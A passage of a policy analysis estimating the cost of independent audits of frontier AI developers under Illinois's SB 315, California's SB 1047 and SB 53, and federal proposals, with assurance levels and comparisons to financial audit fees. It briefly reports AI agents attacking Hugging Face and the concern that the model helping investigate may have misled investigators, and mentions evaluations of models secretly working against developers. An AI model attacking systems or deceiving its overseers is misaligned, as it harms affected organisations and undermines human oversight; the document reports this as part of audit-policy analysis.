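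Regulators are hiring from the same small group of specialists. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. EU Careers (2026) advertised in July for more people to build and run model evaluations. Developers compete for the same researchers and can usually pay more, so fees will probably rise if many signatories need evaluators at once.

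### The cost of running the tests

Computing is also becoming a major expense. METR used about $400,000 in credits, provided free by OpenAI, to investigate the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the work took six days instead of the planned two. The credits were worth 8% of the $5 million that Astral Codex Ten had estimated for METR's yearly budget.

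METR used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to examine about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages in its incident investigation. At an assumed minute per message, people would have needed almost 1,200 hours to read them, or about six full days for 24 readers. Their time would have cost $175,000 at $150 an hour, less than the credits, but METR doesn't have 24 people available to do it. Evaluators who test AI agents before release face the same problem, because agents can work for a long time and leave far more text than a small team can read.

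Relying on a model also made the findings less certain. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time". An evaluator could reduce the uncertainty by having people check a sample of the model's work. Rereading 5% of the 70,000 messages at two minutes each would take about 117 hours and add $17,500 to the cost.

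## Which laws require an independent audit

Of the laws covered here, only the Illinois act requires a compliance audit. California's legislature passed an audit requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. California and New York both considered an audit requirement again in 2025, but the law firm Cooley confirms that neither state's current law includes one.

The table compares the Illinois audit with two Californian versions that never took effect.

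| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 as of July 2025 (audit later removed) | SB 315 (Illinois law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits begin | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2030 | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, if later |
| What the auditor checks | The bill's safety duties | Whether the company followed its own framework, and whether the framework is clear enough to check | The act's framework and reporting duties, including whether the company followed its own framework |
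| What the public sees | Redacted report | Anonymized information in the attorney general's yearly report | Redacted report and a summary |
| What the state receives | Redacted report, and the full one on request | Summary | Redacted report |
| How long the company keeps the report | While the model is available, plus five years | Five years | While a frontier model is deployed, plus five years |
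| Maximum penalty for the auditor | $50,000, then $100,000; $10 million for related violations | $10,000 per violation | None in the act |

### The audit in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required developers of covered models to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had met its safety duties. The bill mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million.

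Before training a model, the bill would have required a developer to have strong cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down and a written safety framework. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack, and take reasonable care to prevent one. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An auditor would therefore have had to judge whether the company's precautions were reasonable, as well as whether the company had taken them.

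Other parts of the bill would have made the auditor's work easier. The developer would have had to state the framework's requirements objectively and specifically enough for an outsider to check them, and record its tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them.

The auditor's report had to contain:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply
- any failures to comply, with recommendations
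- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff had the responsibility and authority to ensure compliance
- the lead auditor's signature

Auditors could see whatever unredacted material they needed. The developer had to publish the report and send a copy to the attorney general. It could redact only what would endanger public safety, reveal trade secrets or disclose legally confidential information. The attorney general could ask for the full report, which was exempt from public-records requests.

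The bill barred auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in the report, but its penalty clause had two drafting errors. The clause cited the paragraph on publishing the report instead of the one on false statements, and it tied the $50,000 limit to a section on operators of computing clusters. The first error might not have mattered much, because the same clause covered auditors who broke the audit rules intentionally or recklessly.

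A developer that skipped its audit would probably have faced a court order but no fine, because the bill's fines for developers applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Those fines started at up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training.

Audits would have started in January 2026, a year before the state's deadline to issue its first binding rules for them. In that first year, auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow, and hardly any existed.

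An earlier version of the bill could have cost developers much more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *SB 1047*, shows that the committee's amendments made audits mandatory. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before it could use or release a model. If a delayed release costs $10 million a week, as assumed earlier, a two-week wait for the certificate would have cost $20 million. The final bill replaced the certificate with a yearly audit that could not delay a release.

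### The argument over cost in 2024

Supporters said the bill would be cheap to comply with but did not estimate the price of an audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and would not create "exorbitant costs for startups". It argued that the bill covered only models whose computing cost more than $100 million, and that the required risk assessments resembled those developers already claimed to do.

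The $100 million threshold supports the point about startups. If an audit cost $1 million, an assumed figure, it would equal at most 1% of the computing cost of any newly trained model covered by the bill. But the threshold is not evidence of what an auditor would charge a large developer.

Opponents included three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. The committee's analysis quotes the California Chamber of Commerce objecting that the version then in print would have required developers to certify that a model lacked dangerous capabilities before they had trained it, and might have made them liable for what other people did with models they had released openly. Neither side appears to have published a cost estimate for the audit.

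Governor Gavin Newsom's veto did not rest on compliance costs either. In passages quoted in a July 2025 California Legislature committee analysis, he objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards without considering how a system would be used, and he wanted rules based on evidence about AI's capabilities and risks. He came closest to a cost argument when he warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He agreed that developers should have safety protocols and face enforceable consequences, so the veto is not evidence that audits were too expensive.

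### How California and New York dropped their audits

SB 53 originally did not require an audit. The committee that considered it in July 2025 added the requirement. It compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams, and cited the expert group Newsom had convened after his veto, which had recommended independent checks on developers.

The main objection was that too few qualified auditors existed. People who commented on the expert group's draft had said that the field was immature, that it lacked standards and that auditors would have difficulty getting access to models. The committee responded by delaying the requirement until 2030, but it also argued that government should help new markets grow when they serve the public. The delay was a compromise, because starting a mandate too early could force developers to hire unqualified auditors, while firms have little reason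 to train qualified ones without a mandate.

The audit would have been narrower than SB 1047's. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own framework over the past year, and would have listed any passages too vague to check. The audit team would have had to include an expert in corporate compliance and an expert in the safety of these models.

Opponents again gave no figures. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned of "substantial compliance costs", and the Chamber of Progress described a "heavy administrative burden", but both were responding to a version of the bill that did not yet include the audit. In August, when the audit was still in the bill, a fiscal analysis by the California Legislature estimated the bill's cost to the state but not to developers.

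California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, does not require an independent audit. Legislators seem to have added an audit requirement to the bill and later removed it without any published estimate of what it would cost developers.

New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement. In July 2025, a California legislative committee analysis called the requirement arguably the most significant difference between the two states' bills. The analysis cited an early version of the New York bill, so it is unclear whether legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill or during later negotiations with the governor.

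### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

The Illinois bill requiring an audit passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

#### When the first audit is due

The act requires a large frontier developer to "annually retain" an auditor from January 1, 2028, but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The duty to have a safety framework begins on the same day, so an auditor would have almost nothing to check in January. A compliance officer would do better to sign the contract early in the year and schedule most of the work for the end.

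A company whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, if it is already a frontier developer. Its audit duty would start 90 days later, on March 31.

#### Who may audit

The Illinois General Assembly requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but it does not require a license or accreditation. An accounting firm with that experience could qualify, but one that waits until 2028 to hire its first specialists might not.

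The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In US financial auditing, that phrase refers to an established set of rules. Frontier AI audits don't appear to have an equivalent, so the developer and the auditor will have to agree on a method.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The act does not define "financial interest", so some cases are unclear. For example, METR accepts free computing from developers, and an accounting firm's retirement fund might hold shares in Google's parent company. Lawyers would need to settle such questions before anyone signed a contract.

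#### What the auditor checks

The audit covers the duties in one section of the act, which include publishing, following and reviewing the framework, releasing transparency reports, summarizing risk from internal use for the state, and not making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Registration, whistleblower protections and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports are in other sections. The auditor would still look at how the company handles incidents, because the framework has to describe it.

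Cooley describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole act, but the clause refers only to "this Section". A developer could limit the fee by writing the narrower scope into the contract.

The report must include:

- whether the developer "substantially complied"
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible
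- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts
- the method and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

#### What the auditor can see

The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the act. To protect its secrets, it may restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions slow the work and add travel costs.

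The clause gives the auditor access to materials, but it does not mention access to the model or expressly allow the auditor to run tests or interview employees. An auditor could hardly assess internal controls without speaking to the staff who operate them, so the contract should provide for interviews.

#### What becomes public

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. The redaction rules are the same as for the developer's other documents. Lawyers and security staff therefore have less than a month to agree on the public version.

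Even if state officials ask to see the report, the developer may give them a redacted version. But the act exempts full reports and auditors' working papers held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation.

Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. The risk is greater in Illinois because the state can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks, and an auditor's list of deviations identifies possible violations. Developers will probably pay lawyers to review the draft closely.

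#### How long to keep the report

The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as "a frontier model" is deployed, plus five years. The wording does not tie this period to the models covered by the audit, so a company that deployed frontier models until 2040 would have to keep its 2028 report until 2045.

### What drives the price

The price of an audit depends most on whether the auditor checks that the company followed its framework or judges whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 40%. To check compliance, an auditor needs the date of the test, the score and a record of what the company did next. To judge adequacy, the auditor needs biologists who can decide whether the test measures the danger and whether 40% is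 a sensible limit. They might also have to rerun the test. Checking compliance could take a few hours, while judging adequacy could take as long as the four-week outside evaluations under the EU code.

Illinois mostly requires the cheaper kind of audit, which checks whether a developer did what it said it would do. The developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics and then follow that description, but the act sets no minimum level of safety for the auditor to apply. SB 1047 would have required a more expensive audit because it held developers to a standard of reasonable care.

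The ban on false statements makes the Illinois audit harder than a check of records. If a developer says its model poses little catastrophic risk, an auditor can't tell whether this is materially misleading without examining the risk. Assessing internal controls also requires judgment. Cooley expects AI audits to go further and verify the "actual effectiveness" of safeguards. The act does not clearly require this, but an auditor who has to sign a public report might do more than the minimum.

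Terms that the act leaves undefined will also affect the fee. Suppose a company promised 200 tests in a year and ran one of them two days late. Checking a sample of 20 tests may be enough if the auditor considers that delay immaterial, but the auditor may have to check all 200 if every late test counts as a material deviation.

Developers can best reduce the audit fee by keeping good records. Cooley recommends building audit-ready procedures well before 2028 and keeping consistent records of model evaluations, risk assessments and incident responses. Developers can also reduce the fee by promising less, because an auditor can check a short, vague framework quickly. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have discouraged vague frameworks by requiring auditors to list unclear passages. The Illinois act lets auditors recommend improvements but doesn't specifically require them to report vagueness.

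If an audit cost more than $1 million, the maximum fine for a first violation, a developer could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. But the damage to its reputation would probably deter it.

### The federal proposals

Congress is considering three major proposals that would add federal checks. The AI policy publication Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before developers release an advanced model, which could cause expensive delays. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, whose staff would have to spend time supporting them.

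None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so Illinois would probably still require its audit. Illinois accepts an equivalent federal law only if that law also requires independent third-party audits, and evaluations by government staff might not meet that requirement. If they don't, developers would have to pay for both the Illinois audit and the federal process.

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, does not appear to have published an estimate of private costs for any of the three bills. It normally estimates costs after a committee approves a bill. Even then, the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 requires a dollar figure for private costs only if they reach $100 million a year in 1996 dollars, or roughly $200 million today. If a bill covered five to eight companies, each would have to spend about $25 million to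 $40 million a year to reach that amount.

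## What an independent audit of a frontier developer costs

The Illinois act requires an audit every year but leaves the price to the developer and its auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives prices for audits at four depths, but it calls them loose estimates with very high uncertainty and shows no calculations. Its many contributors include staff of Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, all of which could sell such audits. These organizations might gain from high prices, but low prices would help persuade legislators to require audits, so it is hard to say which way this would bias the figures.

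### What each assurance level buys

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given the auditor's access, time and methods.

| Level | Estimated price | Time | The auditor's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | $300,000 to $600,000 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one AI system, its written reasoning and some internal documents |
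| AAL-2, moderate | About $1 million or more | At least several months | A partial view of the models' internals, training and test logs, decision records, and staff in several departments |
| AAL-3, high | Several million dollars a year | Several years | All models, training data and safety discussions, and any relevant employee |
| AAL-4, very high | Several million dollars a year | Continuous | All of the above, plus the computing hardware, with unannounced inspections |

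Suppose a developer says that its new model can't reliably help with cyberattacks. At AAL-1, the auditor runs their own tests on the model, reads what the developer provides and interviews a few key staff. The auditor would probably notice if the model wrote working attack code in a standard test. But they would have to take the developer's word for how it trained the model, and they would learn little about its other models. The paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

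At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the company released the same model it tested. The auditor also compares the release checklist with what employees say happened. These checks can reveal carelessness or selective reporting, such as running a test five times and publishing the best result. They can still miss a problem in records the auditor didn't sample, or a model the company kept secret.

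An AAL-3 auditor would track how the company uses its computing power, which should expose any large training run it had not disclosed. AAL-4 is for parties that expect cheating, such as the United States and China checking each other's compliance with an agreement. At that level, separate teams would inspect data centers at short notice and test chips for tampering. The extra money for these two levels therefore pays mostly for catching deliberate deception rather than the mistakes that cheaper audits mainly catch.

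In January 2026 the paper described only AAL-1 as achievable right away. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, so a compliance budget for 2028 can probably leave out AAL-3 and AAL-4.

### How many days of work the money buys

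At $3,000 a day, the rate The Future Society assumed for outside experts, $500,000 pays for 167 auditor-days, or almost seven weeks of work by a team of five. For the same team, $300,000 would cover four weeks, $600,000 eight weeks and $1 million about 13 weeks. These times fit the paper's descriptions of AAL-1 and AAL-2, so the two lower prices are at least plausible for a small team of well-paid experts.

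Whether $500,000 covers the audit depends on the daily rate and on whether the auditor gets free computing. At $5,000 a day per auditor, it pays the team for only four weeks. If the auditor also had to buy $400,000 of computing, as much as METR used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, the remaining $100,000 would cover 33 auditor-days at the lower rate of $3,000.

The prices for AAL-3 and AAL-4 look too low. At $3,000 a day, $3 million buys 1,000 auditor-days, which is fewer than five people working all year. They would have to follow every major training run and release at a large company, and no money would be left for monitoring equipment. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose work covers several developers, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

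A recent engagement offers another check on the AAL-2 price. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements on November 16, 2026, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models from inside the company. Apollo will have six people there for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

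That comes to about 500 auditor-days, which would cost $1.5 million at $3,000 a day. If each person instead costs Apollo $300,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, the total is $600,000. Apollo's access to unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers resembles AAL-2. But Apollo is studying only one kind of risk, so an AAL-2 audit of a whole company could easily cost more than $1 million.

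### The choices in buying an audit

Developers can make an audit cheaper or more thorough in several ways. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out options for checking whether a company follows its own framework. It does not cover whether the framework is good enough.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
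|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts it | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in each risk |
| Information | Public documents and organization charts | Internal reports and staff interviews as well | Records of daily operations and technical systems as well |
| How to judge compliance | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a full list of specific controls |
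| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |

The information an auditor examines probably affects the price most. An organization chart may show a safety committee that never meets, and an auditor who reads only the chart will not learn that it never meets. Interviews and meeting minutes would show this but take more time to review. Technical evidence, such as the company's code and monitoring systems, also requires people who can understand it.

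The method of judging compliance also affects what audits cost in later years. An auditor working only from a framework's promise to "protect model weights from theft" has to decide what counts as protection. A list of controls gives the auditor questions with clear answers, such as whether a manager approved each person's access and whether the company removed access within a day when someone left. Writing the list costs more in the first year, but the next auditor can reuse it. Companies can also have the auditor grade how mature each process is, which requires more judgment than checking whether a control exists.

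Homewood and colleagues also consider whether a company should postpone some development or releases until it complies in key areas. At the $10 million a week assumed earlier for a delayed release, a one-week delay would cost far more than the audit. Illinois does not require such delays. The act fixes the timing and what the public sees, so a developer there can save money mainly on the auditor, the evidence and the method.

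### The price of an Illinois audit

The Illinois audit's review of the organization resembles AAL-2, because the auditor reads unredacted documents, assesses internal controls and reports whether the company kept its promises. The audit's technical side could be weaker than AAL-1, because the act doesn't expressly require the auditor to test a model.

The following budget for a first audit assumes the number of days for each task and a rate of $3,000 a day:

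| Task | Auditor-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and checking for conflicts of interest | 15 | $45,000 |
| Turning the framework into a list of controls | 20 | $60,000 |
| Comparing a sample of promises with company records | 50 | $150,000 |
| Interviewing staff and assessing internal controls | 30 | $90,000 |
| Checking transparency reports and public statements about risk | 25 | $75,000 |
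| Writing the report and answering the company's comments | 20 | $60,000 |
| Total | 160 | $480,000 |

Testing a model on four risks would add the $480,000 in evaluators' fees estimated earlier, bringing the total to $960,000, close to the AAL-2 estimate. A developer that already pays for outside evaluations under the EU code could avoid most of these fees by giving the auditor those results. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a first Illinois audit would cost $500,000 to $1 million. The lower end seems more likely because the act mostly requires a check of records.

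Quotes may vary widely at first, because even law firms describe the audit differently. Cooley reads it as covering the whole act, while Wilson Sonsini describes it as covering the act's framework requirements. If those exclude the transparency reports and public statements, the audit in the example would cost $75,000 less. Crowell & Moring writes that the auditor will examine "model risks and mitigations", which could involve technical testing. One auditor could quote twice as much as another who reads the clause differently.

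Professional standards could also raise the price. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields, so an accounting firm might insist on more evidence than the cheapest reading of the act requires.

### The developer's own costs

An audit also uses a lot of the company's time. Managers negotiate the terms, employees sit for interviews and lawyers supervise what the auditor sees. The hours below are assumed, at $150 an hour for staff and $1,000 an hour for outside counsel:

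| Task | Staff hours | Outside counsel hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor and negotiating the contract | 60 | 20 | $29,000 |
| Coordinating the audit | 250 | 0 | $37,500 |
| Collecting records | 400 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Preparing for and attending interviews | 120 | 0 | $18,000 |
| Setting up secure access | 80 | 0 | $12,000 |
| Supervising disclosure and redacting the report | 100 | 40 | $55,000 |
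| Responding to the findings | 40 | 0 | $6,000 |
| Total | 1,050 | 60 | $217,500 |

With the $480,000 fee, the whole audit would cost about $700,000. The company's staff time in that total could cost much less. The language-model estimate for New York's abandoned audit requirement was only 300 to 400 staff hours, worth $45,000 to $60,000 at the same rate.

Collecting records is the largest cost, and it rises if the records are scattered among many teams. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person as the auditor's contact and involving lawyers early. Cooley advises companies to consider legal privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, because showing a privileged document to an outsider can end that protection.

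Secure access is necessary because an auditor may see information that thieves or competitors want. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 caused by third parties, not necessarily auditors. A developer can reduce the risk by logging every file the auditor opens and keeping the most sensitive ones in a supervised reading room, though it pays for any days this adds to the audit.

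#### Internal audit

Some developers may also want an internal audit team, which checks the company's practices all year and normally reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says the idea has received comparatively little attention in AI. Illinois does not require such a team. *Frontier AI Auditing* says internal auditors are not independent enough to replace outside ones.

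Three full-time internal auditors at $150 an hour would cost $900,000 a year, more than the entire outside audit in the example. If their records let the outside auditor skip 30 days of testing and saved other employees 200 hours of collecting documents, the company would save $120,000, or 13% of the team's cost. A developer would therefore need another reason to create the team, such as fixing a broken promise before an outside auditor has to report the breach publicly.

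### What could change the price

#### The supply of auditors

Critics in California worried about the lack of auditors and standards. In May, NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, told Illinois legislators that this lack made the audit impossible to carry out, but it gave no estimate of what an audit would cost.

A shortage of people is probably not the main obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. If five to eight large developers each needed 160 auditor-days, the Illinois audits would occupy only four to six people for a year. If each developer needed 333 auditor-days, the amount $1 million buys, the audits would occupy eight to twelve people.

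Finding one firm with all the necessary skills is harder. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) point out in their column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that accounting firms know how to audit an organization against a set of controls but have yet to build frontier AI expertise into their methods. Evaluation organizations have the expertise, but they test models and don't certify compliance. The columnists also argue that many of these organizations have research relationships with developers that the act forbids. That goes too far, because the act bars financial interests, which a research relationship doesn't always involve. Both columnists help run an AI assurance company, so they may benefit if readers conclude that existing firms can't do the work.

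An accounting firm could solve the problem by subcontracting to an evaluation organization. That would probably raise the price, because the two firms would have to coordinate and the lead auditor would need to check the subcontractor's work before signing the report.

Demand for audits will begin before the Illinois deadline. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. Six companies looking for auditors at the same time could push prices up, but the early work would give auditors a year of practice before 2028.

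New licensing rules could have a similar mixed effect. California has decided to create a registry of AI auditors and bar unregistered ones from offering or conducting audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia is studying a licensing system. Under a draft federal bill described by DLA Piper (2026), the federal government would license the organizations that audit large frontier developers. Registration costs money and may exclude some firms at first. Common standards should later make it easier for new firms to enter and for developers to compare quotes.

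#### Liability

Auditors are usually much smaller than the companies they would audit, and one lawsuit could cost an auditor more than many years of fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of a developer that sues over an honest but damaging report. If an auditor faced a 1% chance of losing $20 million, its expected loss would be $200,000. Adding that to a $480,000 fee would raise the fee by more than 40%. Some auditors might refuse the riskiest clients at any price.

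Legal protection for auditors would lower the price of an audit, but an auditor who can't be sued has less reason to be careful. The paper therefore recommends protecting only auditors who follow established good practice, and warns against rules that would leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

#### Automation and repeat audits

AI tools could read all of a company's test records instead of a sample. If they halved the 50 days spent comparing promises with records, the fee would fall by $75,000, minus the cost of computing. According to the paper, automation should reduce costs over time, but auditors may need to spend more on computing as the risks grow.

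A second audit can reuse the list of controls and much of the planning. If that saves 25 auditor-days, the fee drops from $480,000 to $405,000. But developers change quickly, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends extra reviews after major events such as new releases. Six such reviews a year at five days each would cost $90,000, which is more than the $75,000 saved on the second audit.

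### When the audited company pays

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it the next year, so the auditor may soften its report to keep the client, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Evaluation organizations also depend on developers for access to future models. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the field's independence.

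OpenAI's recent agreements show how complicated independence can be. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but can't ask it to cut a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator open to such an offer would have a reason to please the company it was assessing.

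Limiting how much of an auditor's income comes from any one client could help protect its independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that other fields often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as a threat to its independence. To keep a $480,000 audit below 10%, a firm would need more than $4.8 million in yearly fees. A firm that audited only six frontier developers, at equal prices, would get 17% of its income from each. Such a limit would favor large accounting firms, unless regulators set it higher for AI or specialist firms found other clients. But these large firms have a different conflict of interest, because they may also want to sell consulting services to the developers they audit.

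Another solution is for someone other than the developer to choose the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, funded by an opt-in industry fee. The audits would still cost about the same, but companies would also pay for the body. If it cost $2.5 million a year, like the New York office in the earlier example, and eight large developers split that equally, it would add $312,500 to each $480,000 audit, an increase of 65%. If 50 companies split it, it would add $50,000 each.

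A levy on revenue would shift more of the cost to larger developers. At 0.01%, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay $2 million a year and one with $500 million would pay $50,000. The largest companies would then pay for part of their smaller competitors' audits, which they would probably resist.

Insurers could also pay for audits, and they have a strong reason to want accurate ones because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. They would presumably recover the cost through higher premiums. But some have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, so they have no reason to pay for an audit of that risk.

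## Financial audit fees as a comparison

No frontier developer appears to have published what it paid for an AI audit. But companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose every year what they pay their financial auditors, so the price of checking a very large company's accounts is public.

In a financial audit, an independent accounting firm checks whether a company's accounts fairly show its revenue, costs, assets and debts. The auditors compare a sample of transactions with invoices, contracts and bank records, then give an opinion on whether the accounts follow accepted accounting rules. At larger listed companies they also give an opinion on internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve every large payment. US securities law requires listed companies to buy an audit because investors can't inspect the books themselves and managers have an incentive to make the results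 look better than they are.

### What listed companies pay

The median audit fee among about 470 S&P 500 companies was $7.96 million for fiscal 2024, according to *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving, and Financial Leaders See Room* from FERF, the research arm of an association of finance executives. The mean was higher, at $12.2 million, because the top quarter of companies paid 58.5% of the total.

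Audit fees grow more slowly than revenue. Companies with $1 billion to $5 billion in revenue paid 0.116% of it, and those above $5 billion paid 0.057%. At those rates, a company with $2 billion in revenue would pay $2.3 million, and one with $20 billion would pay $11.4 million.

The largest technology companies pay an even smaller share. The fees in the table come from Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) and Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement. A proxy statement is the document a company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting.

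| Company | Year | Revenue | Audit fee | Share of revenue | Change in fee from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2025 | Above $400 billion | $37.9 million | Under 0.01% | +22% |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | About $282 billion | $53.9 million | 0.019% | −4% |
| Meta | 2025 | $201 billion | $25.9 million | 0.013% | +21% |

Size explains only part of the difference. Microsoft has about 30% less revenue than Alphabet but pays 42% more for its audit. FERF warns against benchmarking by size alone, because the cost depends mainly on the complexity of the business, the number of transactions, the quality of internal controls and the number of countries involved.

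Audit fees also vary by industry and region. US manufacturers paid an average of 0.49% of revenue from 2013 to 2018, and retailers paid 0.10%, according to the International Federation of Accountants' *Audit Fees Survey*. European companies paid about a third as much as American ones, relative to revenue.

### Applying the ratios to AI developers

At 0.116% of revenue, a developer just above the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold would pay about $580,000 for a financial audit. This estimate is probably too low, because the ratio comes from companies with at least twice as much revenue, and smaller companies tend to pay a larger share. In the IFAC data, US companies worth $2 billion to $10 billion paid 0.20% of revenue, and those worth $300 million to $2 billion paid 0.46%. At those ratios, the developer's fee would be $1 million or $2.3 million.

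Anthropic is at the other end of the range. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune described in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Four quarters at that level would make $68 billion. The possible fees differ widely:

| Ratio applied to $68 billion | Share of revenue | Implied financial audit fee |
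|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 companies above $5 billion | 0.057% | $39 million |
| Microsoft | 0.019% | $13 million |
| Meta | 0.013% | $9 million |
| Alphabet | 0.0095% | $6 million |

The highest and lowest figures are both hard to believe. At $39 million, Anthropic would pay more than Alphabet, which has almost six times its revenue. At $6 million, Anthropic would pay less than the median S&P 500 company, although Anthropic's revenue is probably several times larger.

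A better estimate accounts for how audit fees change with company size. Alphabet has about twice Meta's revenue and pays 46% more in audit fees. If fees followed the same pattern for smaller companies, one with $68 billion in revenue would pay about $14 million. This pattern is based on only two companies, and Microsoft doesn't fit it, but applying Microsoft's ratio of fees to revenue gives a similar estimate.

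A first Illinois audit would cost an estimated $500,000 to $1 million. For the developer with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.1% to 0.2% of revenue and could roughly equal the cost of its financial audit. For Anthropic, it is about 0.001% of revenue and 4% to 7% of the cost of a $14 million financial audit.

An AI audit probably costs about the same at both companies because the amount of work depends little on sales. Selling more subscriptions creates more transactions for a financial auditor to check, but the safety framework still covers the same ten topics. The company with 136 times the revenue may have more models and more teams to interview, so its fee should be somewhat higher, but far less than 136 times as high.

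A fixed cost of this kind is hardest on small companies. If Illinois had set its threshold at $50 million in revenue, a $500,000 audit would take 1% of the smallest covered company's revenue, compared with 0.1% at the actual threshold of $500 million. Estimating the price from the ratio of financial audit fees to revenue would miss this heavier burden on small companies and greatly overestimate the price for the largest ones.

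### Why the two audits differ in price

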